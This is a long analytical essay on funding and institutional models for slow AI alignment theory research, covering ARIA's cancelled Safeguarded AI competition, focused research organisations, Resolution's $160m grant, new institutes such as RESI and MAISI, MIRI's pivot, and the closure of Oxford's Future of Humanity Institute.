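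The organisation would have had little guaranteed time. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, ARIA planned to notify applicants on 17 November, and the work was to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In that time, the founders would have had to hire staff, build a secure workplace and meet technical milestones agreed with ARIA. Other teams in the programme were due to hand over their finished software in August or September 2027, and the organisation would have had to maintain it with only a few months of ARIA funding left.

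ARIA asked applicants to forecast how their measures of success would improve over the two years, given both their own work and general progress in AI.

### The cancellation

ARIA announced on 28 November 2025 that it had stopped the competition. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, the independent evaluator, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the abilities the £18m was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary frontier models, so a dedicated team would add much less than he had believed.

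ARIA quickly decided to abandon the selection process. Close to the application deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. He had not considered ending the process early until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

The rest of the programme changed more slowly. Dalrymple chose to become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, announced the change and reported that ARIA had also dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications, meaning software that controls physical systems such as power grids. ARIA again cited the speed of AI progress. It had hoped that developers might not release high-risk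 AI openly, which would have left a role for its restricted workflow, but now thought this hope mistaken. The existing applications projects would continue to their scheduled end, and the theory and software teams kept the same contracts, funding and objectives.

In May 2026, Ammann set out a second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that ARIA had moved the £18m into expanded theory and software work. She also judged a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aimed instead to make society more resilient.

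| | Dalrymple's thesis, 2024 | Ammann's thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can work inside a gatekeeper | Let people verify the large amounts of code and other work that AI produces |
| Machine-learning organisation | One host, with £18m | Cancelled |
| Theory and software | A language for world models, specifications and proofs | The same foundations, for a wider range of systems |
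| First applications | Cyber-physical systems, such as power grids | Cybersecurity |
| Route to wider safety | International agreement on gatekeepers | Open tools that others keep using after 2027 |

The work has since become faster and more practical. ARIA's later programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a rolling call, opened in September 2026, that funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team tries to break what they build. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and may fund none in a given round.

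### Good management or a broken promise?

A variant of the earlier model of delay supports ARIA's decision. In it, a result loses its value once developers create the same capability themselves. Suppose the chance of this happening is the same each year, and the median time until it happens is one year. A team that delivers after two years then has a 25% chance of finishing before developers do. If the median is four years, the chance is 71%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a forecast of faster progress can turn a good project into a poor one before it starts.

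Stopping early also kept the loss small. The first phase had a budget of £1m, compared with £18m for the second. Under a conventional grant, ARIA might have discovered the problem in 2026 and kept paying until the end of 2027.

It is harder to say whether Dalrymple was right about the capabilities. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit by itself, work that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This supports Dalrymple's view that general models would improve quickly. But rebuilding existing software is different from writing an accurate model of a power grid or training a controller that somebody can prove safe. Nobody ran the £18m project for comparison, so the saving is still a forecast.

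Applicants had reason to see the decision differently, because they had spent months on a proposal and asked other funders for at least £3.6m. ARIA had also encouraged them to collect letters from people who would join if they won. The other funders' pledges depended on ARIA's grant, so the cancellation released those funders too. A requirement for matching money normally protects a project by giving it a second source of support, but here the project could lose both sources at once.

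In its first call, ARIA warned teams that they might all fall short of its standard. This warning was only partly relevant, because teams could reduce that risk by writing a better proposal but could do nothing about the speed of frontier AI. A researcher considering a similar competition could reasonably conclude that the promised organisation may be cancelled before it opens, and those with secure jobs have the most to lose by applying. This is an inference from researchers' incentives, since no applicant's account supports or contradicts it.

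The cancellation offers only a narrow lesson for slow research, because the cancelled work was a two-year machine-learning project. The mathematical theory, the slowest part of the programme, survived and was part of the area that received the £18m. ARIA also kept the contracts it had signed and withdrew money it had only announced. A research team can therefore rely on an ARPA-style funder more after signing than before, though the director can still redirect its work. A funder could reduce the damage to applicants by paying for every full proposal it invites and announcing in advance what kind of AI progress would make it cancel.

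### Focused research organisations

Researchers in a focused research organisation (FRO) have a more stable goal, because they may change their strategy but not what they are trying to achieve. *About Focused Research Organizations*, from Convergent Research, the American nonprofit that launches most FROs, gives their usual size as 10 to 30 people and their usual lifetime as about five years. The team works towards quantifiable technical milestones and produces public goods, such as a large dataset or a new scientific instrument, that are too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a start-up. An ARPA programme, by contrast, usually coordinates teams that stay at their existing institutions.

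Convergent Research looks for bottlenecks by interviewing leading scientists, holding workshops and inviting proposals. Its staff assess each idea with outside experts and then find out whether any funder in their network is interested. If so, they help the founders write a long technical proposal with specific milestones and a plan for passing on the results. Reviewers ask in detail how other researchers would use the product.

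Convergent Research does not pay for FROs itself, so even an important bottleneck will not get an FRO unless a donor wants to fund it. Convergent Research's *Get involved* reports almost $400m in funding from more than 30 individuals and institutions since 2021. A donor can "anchor" a new FRO with a gift of $10m or more, or join an existing one with at least $1m, often on condition that the FRO makes adequate progress. The total cost of an FRO varies with the project.

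Near the end, the team concentrates on getting its product used. It may publish its data and software, license inventions to companies, join a larger project, or set up new companies and nonprofits that continue the service. Convergent Research promises that academics and nonprofits will still be able to use the inventions for research for free, whatever the commercial plan. It expects the staff to find work easily, because by then they may be the leading experts in a new field. This is plausible for engineers, but a theorist with no product and few publications would have a harder time.

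The example closest to AI safety is the Lean FRO, which began in 2023. It develops Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Its task is to make Lean faster, easier to use and better at finding proofs automatically. The work required is clear without a new theory of mathematics, and users can tell whether each new version is an improvement. Safety researchers benefit because they can use Lean to check theorems about topics such as debate, including theorems that AI systems prove.

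The model is also spreading to Britain. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) introduced the first two UK FROs from Convergent Research, which had already launched ten in the United States. Both started in April 2026. Echo Labs has £7m from ARIA to measure ecosystems on a large scale and build models that forecast how they change. Meridial has £14m to build a microscope platform that can follow connections between brain cells in living animals. Their founders came through a residency that ARIA and Convergent Research were piloting.

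Neither Echo Labs nor Meridial works on AI safety, but both show what such funders look for. Echo Labs' founders could name three obstacles: slow data collection, incompatible datasets and models that miss change over time. Meridial's founders could describe the instrument they wanted and who would use it. ARIA argues that work like this is too applied for academia and too broad for industry. Parts of alignment theory, by contrast, are often too speculative for academia.

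An FRO's five-year life is also long if AI timelines are short. Under the constant-risk model, a product that becomes useful only at the end of those five years has a 31% chance of being ready before the critical system if the median is three years, and a 3% chance if the median is one year. An FRO that releases usable tools every few months does much better, which favours projects like Lean over those that produce everything at the end. The fixed goal is another weakness when AI moves quickly, because general models could make it unnecessary in year two and the founders have promised not to choose another.

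### When the missing piece is a concept

When the obstacle is an idea nobody has had, a funder can't estimate how many engineers the work needs. Agent foundations researchers, for instance, want to know what it means for an agent to have a goal when the agent is part of the world it is trying to change. A milestone such as "produce a definition within 12 months" would not help, because a team can always produce a definition, and only later work can show whether it was a good one.

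The four lines of theory differ in how easily someone could write a useful milestone. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Line of research | A milestone that outsiders could check | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Predict a change in a network during training before it happens | Whether the change matters for safety |
| Theory of scalable oversight | Prove that honesty wins a debate under agreed assumptions | Whether real judges and AI systems meet the assumptions |
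| Heuristic arguments | Estimate the chance of a rare output better than sampling does, using the same computing power | Whether the method works on the largest models |
| Agent foundations | Prove a theorem about an agreed model of an agent | Whether the model captures what matters about agents |

In the first three cases, the funder would learn something useful from a failed milestone. In agent foundations, the main uncertainty is about the model, and the funder and the team have to agree on a model before they can write the milestone. A strict programme would reward the team for proving theorems about a poor model and penalise it for spending the year finding a better one.

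FROs are not designed for this work. Convergent Research lists two relevant "near-misses" among the proposals it receives: hiring 20 excellent researchers to pursue individual blue-sky projects in the same building, and directly attacking the biggest intellectual challenge in a field. A proposal for an agent foundations FRO could easily be both.

An ARPA programme is more flexible. Its director can manage a search for a missing concept if it is already clear what the concept must do. When Dalrymple began Safeguarded AI, nobody had the mathematical language that his gatekeeper needed, but he could describe its requirements. It had to represent both continuous and discrete systems, combine ordinary probabilities with uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, and let people build large models out of smaller ones. Theorists could test a candidate language against these requirements even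 though nobody could tell them how to find one. Much of agent foundations is at an earlier stage, where researchers still disagree about what the missing concepts must do.

Early signs of progress are still weak evidence. Dalrymple's plan to check whether theorists built on one another's work is sensible because it rewards results that colleagues can use. But colleagues who share a framework may also share its mistakes, and researchers in the same programme have an incentive to cite one another. Someone outside the group would have to judge whether the framework is right.

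Concepts can also take a long time to reach users. Ammann compares the programme's highest ambition to the relational model, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which became the basis of most modern databases. Codd was working at IBM, outside any milestone programme, and the first commercial database to use SQL, the language built on his idea, appeared in 1979. Safeguarded AI has about three and a half years for the whole process. In the schedule that ARIA published in 2025, theorists would hand over a full specification of their language in September 2026, and software teams would finish implementing it a year later. If the theorists had needed one more year, the software teams would have had about three months to finish implementing the specification before the programme ended.

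## Large independent nonprofit institutes

Nonprofit institutes usually have no closing date, and their leaders can let a theorist spend a year looking for a better definition. Those leaders still have to persuade donors to keep funding the work, and an institute pursuing only one slow idea has little to show them if that idea stalls. An institute with several can abandon one and move its staff to another, but few nonprofits in alignment theory have been big enough to do this.

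### Resolution's portfolio

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit, and they say no large organisation for alignment theory existed before theirs. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. He previously helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind and worked on the theory of debate. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

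In its launch post, Resolution set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Many would work in Berkeley, California, and others remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. By August, Resolution had merged with Timaeus, found an office and hired almost 30 people, according to a job advertisement in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

Timaeus had pioneered the use of singular learning theory in alignment, and Resolution's founders describe it as one of the few groups to carry pure theory through to applications on models with billions of parameters. They also explain that the theory was not enough by itself, because developers might use it to find when in training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, but not to decide which behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight deals with that choice, but its theorists need to know what a network is likely to learn. The two groups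 had already worked together on this gap, and that experience was one of their main reasons for merging.

The founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several in parallel and accept that all of them could fail. They list five areas: scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory (in which they include agent foundations) and "personas", the patterns in how a model behaves. Resolution will cover only some of these at first.

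Part of Resolution's work is to develop a better scientific account of how neural networks learn, which could improve training methods fairly soon. The slower part is work on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to change that. Its theorists will instead assume that training has certain convenient properties and prove the guarantees from those assumptions. Other staff will then try to bring real training closer to the assumptions, even if it never fully meets them. A theorem can therefore be of some use to colleagues before anyone knows whether its assumptions hold.

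A handful of research directors will run Resolution's divisions and report to Irving. Each will have wide freedom over research direction, hiring and team culture. The final list of research areas depends on which directors join, whereas the director of an ARPA-style programme designs the research first and then looks for teams. Choosing directors before settling the research areas suits a field in which people disagree about which concepts are missing, because a director can bring an agenda that the institute's leaders would not have thought of.

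The directors' freedom over research does not guarantee them a budget. The job advertisement was for a chief operating officer, who would help Irving decide how to divide money among the bets and maintain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". A director whose work has produced nothing after three years will depend on the leaders taking that phrase seriously when another division asks for the money.

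The divisions share their security and computing. Resolution wants access to the best AI models, partly because its founders expect theory to make automated research more reliable. Developers now withhold some of these models for long periods, and may refuse to share them with an outside group whose security is weak. Strong security costs much the same whether it protects one line of research or six. Resolution plans no large training runs, so it will use most of its computing to run AI systems as research assistants and to do small and medium-sized experiments.

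### The $160m grant

In July 2026, Resolution announced a grant of $160m from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic organisation. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's founders had hoped to raise between $100m and $150m to begin with.

Resolution describes the grant as a base of $108m plus $52m that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for regranting to good alignment research elsewhere and to infrastructure that the whole field uses. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. ARIA cancelled the competition for its £18m organisation after nearly eight months.

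About a third of the money is therefore conditional, and the conditions concern what Resolution puts into its research, not what it finds. This protects theorists in a way that a milestone programme can't, and nobody has to write a milestone for agent foundations. A division could spend two years on a definition, decide it was wrong and start again, and this alone wouldn't cost Resolution any of the $52m. Negative results don't put the money at risk either. Resolution says it will use the money either to make progress or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and a funder that paid only for positive results would discourage the search for such evidence and obstacles.

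The conditions guard against giving Resolution money that would sit unused. Coefficient Giving can easily check whether Resolution has filled its posts and needs more computing. If it hasn't filled them, the extra $52m would be of little use. The conditions don't guard against Resolution filling its posts and still working on the wrong problem.

The grant's conditions on hiring and computing could also influence which research gets done. A team that runs thousands of AI research assistants helps to meet both conditions, while a mathematician who needs only two collaborators does little to meet either. Leaders who want the second part of the grant therefore have a reason to expand the work that expands easily. That may be good policy at Resolution, which has bet on automation anyway, but it puts slow research that needs few people and little computing at a disadvantage.

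The protection also lasts only as long as the money. Resolution has not announced how long the grant should last. If 60 staff cost $600,000 each per year, including computing, the base funding would last three years. At $400,000 each, it would last four and a half, which is still less than the usual life of a focused research organisation. These costs are guesses, and the early years will be cheaper because the staff is still growing. Resolution hopes to raise much more from a mixture of donors once it has demonstrated success with partly automated research. In its launch post, it mentions raising at least ten times the original sum if it can show that it has explored many lines of research successfully in parallel. Findings will matter a great deal at that point, whatever the terms of the first grant.

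Resolution is unusually large. Sampura Research, a new nonprofit building a system in which people and AI jointly oversee other AI, had raised $6.5m, with another $4.2m pledged, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. FAR.AI, an established safety nonprofit, announced in January 2026 that it had raised more than $30m from several funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it linked this diverse funding to keeping its independence.

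### Institutes built around visitors

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in August 2026 with a different plan for bringing theorists together. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers. Goldwasser won the Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The third, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute.

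RESI will organise its research in working groups, each run by one or more leaders who decide how it works. When the institute launched, it had not yet chosen the leaders or the topics, but it suggested several topics, including how to verify work that people delegate to AI, how to design incentives, and what legal mechanisms superintelligence might need. Regular visitors will connect the institute with universities and frontier developers, and RESI expects ideas to reach developers mainly through the people who carry them.

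RESI's founders take modern cryptography as their model. People improvised early codes and patched them each time somebody broke them. Cryptographers then defined precisely what makes a code secure, and invented methods that provably met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Many of those methods have survived decades of attack and enormous growth in computing power. RESI hopes to do the same for AI safety by defining safety properties in advance and designing systems that have them. It also wants to find out whether the guarantees still hold when several such systems are combined. An impossibility result would count as progress, because it would show that the problem had been posed badly.

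Cryptographers had an easier object to study, which weakens this otherwise attractive analogy. They design a code from scratch, whereas a neural network acquires its behaviour in training and nobody fully understands the result. RESI replies that researchers can study the constraints that any system must satisfy, including systems that don't exist yet. This approach works best where people can design a model's surroundings, such as the rules for checking its work.

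Cryptography is also a discouraging precedent on speed. Goldwasser and her colleagues introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the mid-1980s, but the proofs only came into large-scale use about three decades later, with cryptocurrencies. When asked whether its approach is fast enough, RESI answers that "it has to be". It argues more convincingly that definitions and impossibility results can improve current systems along the way, and that AI tools may speed up the rest of the work.

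RESI is recruiting researchers and raising money from the public. Its donation page names the Edward Charles Foundation as host and lists two individual donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet. Small gifts widen an institute's base of support, but individual donations rarely pay for a permanent staff of theorists.

A month later the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a similar institute, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal in July and then taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. MAISI has no parent university or company, but it will hold seminars, working groups and guest lectures as a mathematics department does, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. It will sometimes publish in blogs or lecture notes to avoid waiting for peer review. Its first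 full research semester was due to start in January 2027, and The Logic reported a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester.

Visits let an institute find out cheaply who is good at the work, and they let a professor try a new subject without resigning. But a semester is short for a hard problem. Someone who spends four months learning about agent foundations may go home just as they are becoming useful, unless their university lets them continue.

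### MIRI gives up on its own research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest institute in the field, and its history shows that an institute can drop slow research even when no outside funder cuts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

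From 2013 to 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concentrated on the mathematical foundations of alignment, work that became agent foundations. It ran workshops for researchers from many backgrounds, and its MIRIx programme paid for groups around the world to hold their own. This was a fairly broad effort for a small institute, and much of it went into finding people who might one day contribute.

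According to MIRI, its leaders became more worried in 2017 that AI smarter than people might arrive fairly soon, after looking at investment in AI and the progress of AI projects. They added a more engineering-heavy research programme alongside the mathematical one. By 2020 they thought research was progressing too slowly, both at MIRI and elsewhere, and had become pessimistic that their existing work would pay off in time, so they began what they call a major pivot.

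MIRI took a few years to settle on its new direction. In 2021 and 2022 it published essays on the strategic situation and dialogues with other alignment researchers. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT made many more people willing to discuss extinction, it moved much of its effort into public communication. It expanded its communications team in 2024 and started a programme on technical governance, the study of how governments could monitor and restrict AI in practice. In 2025 that team proposed research on an "off switch" for AI development and drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year.

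MIRI now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the world should stop developing AI until somebody has solved alignment. This account is unusually frank for a research organisation, though MIRI wrote it about itself, in hindsight. MIRI doesn't blame the failure on a shortage of money. The mathematical work was its main focus for about five years, until its leaders followed roughly the reasoning of the delay model and turned to other work.

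An institute can have complete freedom over its agenda and still abandon slow research when its leaders come to expect advanced AI sooner. Resolution faces the same risk, since its founders also think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. To reduce that risk, they have chosen some work that could pay off early and are betting on automation, which MIRI could not do in 2017.

### ARC and the advantage of splitting up

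The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, used to have both a theory team and a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 the testing team left and became METR. Testing was in great demand by then and might have crowded out the theory work if both had stayed in one organisation. After the split, the teams no longer had to compete for the same managers' attention.

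ARC's theorists work mainly on heuristic arguments, which could be used, for example, to estimate the rate of a rare failure. Suppose a network misbehaves only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 1,000. If the signals are independent, the network misbehaves on about one input in a million, so a test on 100,000 inputs would most likely show no failures. A heuristic argument starts with a default estimate like this and corrects it whenever somebody finds a reason to. If the same feature of the input turns on both signals, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The hard part is to say in general which corrections are legitimate, and then to find them automatically in a network with billions of parameters.

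This work has produced conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. Resolution's founders think specialists from outside alignment might be able to settle some of them. ARC's agenda is easier to share with outside researchers than most agent foundations work, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated conjecture without first accepting a theory of AI risk.

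ARC is still small by Resolution's standard. Resolution's founders wrote in June 2026 that ARC and another theory group, Simplex, were scaling up, but that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory.

### What size buys

The main argument Resolution's founders give for size is that different theories can fill one another's gaps. In debate between two AI systems, for example, a theorist may prove that honesty is the best strategy once both play perfectly, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never brings them to perfect play. Learning theory could show which strategies training reaches, so that neither theory has to be complete on its own.

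Frequent contact matters more when time is short. If two organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six chances to correct each other. People who share an office can do it every week. This is a good argument for regular contact, but less clearly an argument for a single employer. AISI's alignment team and Timaeus found that their work fitted together well while they were still separate organisations, and RESI and MAISI hope to get much of the same benefit from visitors.

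Access to models is a stronger reason to be large, at least for research that depends on automation. A group of five theorists can't easily build the security that a developer may demand before it gives access to an unreleased model. Several small groups could share a secure facility. Resolution also hopes to share its automation tools with others, but its founders don't yet know whether a developer's security conditions would allow that.

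Large institutes also make funders' work easier. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check the opportunities. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and plausibly more than $100m. The post is a recruitment notice, so Coefficient Giving has reason to stress the shortage. Still, one grant to Resolution placed more money than most grantmakers could in a year.

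The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI's alignment team ran before some of its members left for Resolution, by contrast spreads its money across many projects. It had more than £27m available by February 2026 and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At roughly £450,000 per project, Coefficient Giving would have needed more than 250 grants to spend $160m. Avoiding that many grants saves the funder a lot of work, but it isn't evidence that the research will be better.

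Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start new AI safety initiatives, on the grounds that nobody is responsible for some critical problems. So Coefficient Giving has not settled on large institutes as a general policy.

### What small groups protect

Teams that share leaders, tools and assumptions can all make the same mistakes. When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it said the field needs "independent teams testing diverse assumptions", including work that would matter if today's main methods stopped improving, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI had no obvious reason to prefer many small teams to one large one, though a developer may find a scattered field easier to deal with than a single well-funded critic.

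A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the two arguments depend on their assumptions. If five independent lines of research each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In this example, putting all five in one institute raises each line's chance of success through contact between the teams, but adds a 30% chance that a shared mistake ruins them all.

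| Arrangement | Each line's chance, without a shared mistake | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate groups | 10% | 41% |
| One institute, contact brings nothing | 10% | 29% |
| One institute, contact helps somewhat | 14% | 37% |
| One institute, contact helps a lot | 20% | 47% |

The institute does better than separate groups only if contact between its teams raises each research line's chance of success from 10% to more than about 16%. Separate groups are never fully independent, since they read the same papers and often have the same donor, so the actual threshold is lower. Resolution's founders also think a single organisation can reduce shared mistakes, because one team may notice a problem that the others missed. They have tried to keep some variety by giving directors autonomy, but they admit that their own staff will be drawn to the same urgent questions.

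That pull is one of their reasons for not joining a frontier developer, where they believe safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. The other is that they might have to announce that alignment is harder than developers claim ("We might need to yell"). Jack Clark welcomed this independence in *Import AI 461*, even though he co-founded Anthropic, a frontier developer. But Resolution also wants access to unreleased models, and it is advertising in Astral Codex Ten for someone to build stronger partnerships with frontier companies. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill for its daily work risks losing it by criticising that developer in public. A small group of theorists who use only public models has much less to lose, although fewer people may listen to it.

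Growing quickly is risky. Nate Thomas, a leader of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that its most important mistake so far had been trying to scale up too quickly, which gave some staff an unexpectedly bad experience. He also blamed much of Redwood's low research output on its organisational structure and weak management. Redwood is only one case, and its work was mostly experimental, but Resolution may face the same risk because it plans to grow to several dozen people in two years and part of its grant depends on hiring.

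Resolution's founders acknowledge that the field already has too few researchers experienced enough to lead new teams, and that recruiting them may make the shortage worse. Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, though it can't match the equity that frontier developers give their staff. Hiring a theorist away from a developer adds someone to alignment theory, but hiring the leader of a four-person nonprofit may cost the field an independent line of research. That second hire is worthwhile only if the new division is better than the group it replaced.

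The effect on junior researchers may last longer. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders concede that this could reduce junior researchers' opportunities. They call this unwelcome because healthy sciences have depended on contact between generations for new ideas, and they ask how the field could create something like postdoctoral posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. The regranting budget could pay for a few of these posts, and Resolution has promised to recommend smaller organisations to funders. RESI's culture favours sharing ideas early over publishing first, and it has promised to protect junior researchers' credit and careers.

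Hiring only experienced people is easy to defend if advanced AI is two or three years away, since a student who starts now may not be ready in time. It is a poor choice if advanced AI is 20 years away, because agent foundations would need new researchers after its present leaders retire. An institute that had hired most of those leaders would have trained few successors.

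## Universities and governments as hosts

Universities take in and train new students every year, so they are an obvious place for research that may outlast the people who start it. A professor with a permanent post can spend years on one definition without asking a donor for a salary, and a famous university's name makes people more willing to consider an unusual subject. Governments can offer powerful computers, more money than most donors can give, and sometimes access to unreleased AI models.

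Public hosts also keep a good deal of control. A university legally employs its researchers and formally receives their grants, so it can stop an institute from hiring even when a donor is willing to pay. Ministers can go further and change a national institute's purpose.

### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began at the University of Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It lasted nearly 19 years, and its researchers helped make the risks of advanced AI an academic subject. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history by one of FHI's first researchers, who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

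In its early years FHI was short of money. Besides its director, it had three paid researchers, who had to write papers that other academics would recognise as proper scholarship. An EU grant paid for work on the ethics of human enhancement, so the team produced what the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions it cared about. FHI published 40 journal papers in under two years, though Sandberg concedes that many of them may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance its mission. According to a comment he quotes, the institute had to do less relevant work because it lacked unrestricted money, and private donors might then take that work as a reason not to give.

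Donors gave much more after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave FHI £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. FHI grew to about 40 staff, started a two-year programme for young researchers and funded doctoral students from across the university. It now had generous, unrestricted money from a donor who shared its aims, which is what most theorists want.

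FHI still needed the Faculty of Philosophy to process its appointments. The faculty had little capacity for this, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring and fundraising, with occasional exceptions. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3m. Its administrators once counted 308 emails that they had to read and write before they could use a small grant that the donor and the university had already approved. FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

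Oxford has said little in public about closing FHI. In a statement, which Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* prints in full, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage it.

Some of the criticism came from FHI's former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once paid for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship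 with the university. Sandberg agrees that FHI invested too little in that relationship.

FHI's position worsened in January 2023, when an offensive email about race that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university later told him that the email had played no part in FHI's closure.

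### Would another department have done the same?

Much of this was particular to Oxford. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Sandberg reports that it was almost impossible to hire senior researchers from other disciplines, a restriction that would have caused less trouble in a computer science department. Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which apparently annoyed the university. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group, was still open in the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024, so the faculty did not treat every unusual institute this way.

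A group doing slow research would probably face other problems at any university. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Most departments have the same priorities as the faculty. A theorist of debate can satisfy a hiring panel by publishing in complexity theory, and a researcher in singular learning theory can do so because the work is recognisably mathematics. Researchers in agent foundations have fewer journals to publish in that their colleagues would respect.

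Universities are also slow to approve unusual spending. In 2020, FHI's Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a pandemic forecasting project to warn the world about a possible second wave. A philanthropist offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept because part of it would have paid outside software engineers. Theorists who want to automate their research will make similar requests, because they need engineers and computing at short notice.

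Although Oxford was 900 years old, its employment rules led FHI to offer jobs as short as those at a start-up. Sandberg writes that dismissing anyone at Oxford was basically impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended roughly 30% of them. He thinks this let it take chances on unusual people. But a theorist on a two-year contract has to look promising after about 18 months, which is less time than many nonprofits allow.

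Oxford's slowness protected FHI for a while. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom described a "magisterial inefficiency" that left "spaces and hiding places" for odd research to grow. In 2024 he told Ough that he should have closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020. Senior staff had discussed moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university altogether, but were reluctant to give up Oxford's name.

A donor who wants to support slow work at a university should therefore settle the host's terms before transferring the money. The terms should cover how many people the group may hire each year, who approves the hires, and whether the grant can follow the researchers if they leave. FHI's experience suggests that these terms matter more than a few million extra pounds. Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than big funding.

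### The Alan Turing Institute turns to defence

Some governments run national institutes to turn research into something the country can use. The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is the UK's institute for AI and data science. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, gave it £100m for five years from 2024, according to Arab 48's *فشل وضعف في الأداء* (2026).

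In July 2025, little more than a year after the institute received that money, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called for new leadership and a focus on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that a state controls itself. Milmo (2025) pointed out in *Minister demands defence-led overhaul of leading AI institute* that this implied less work on health and the environment. Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

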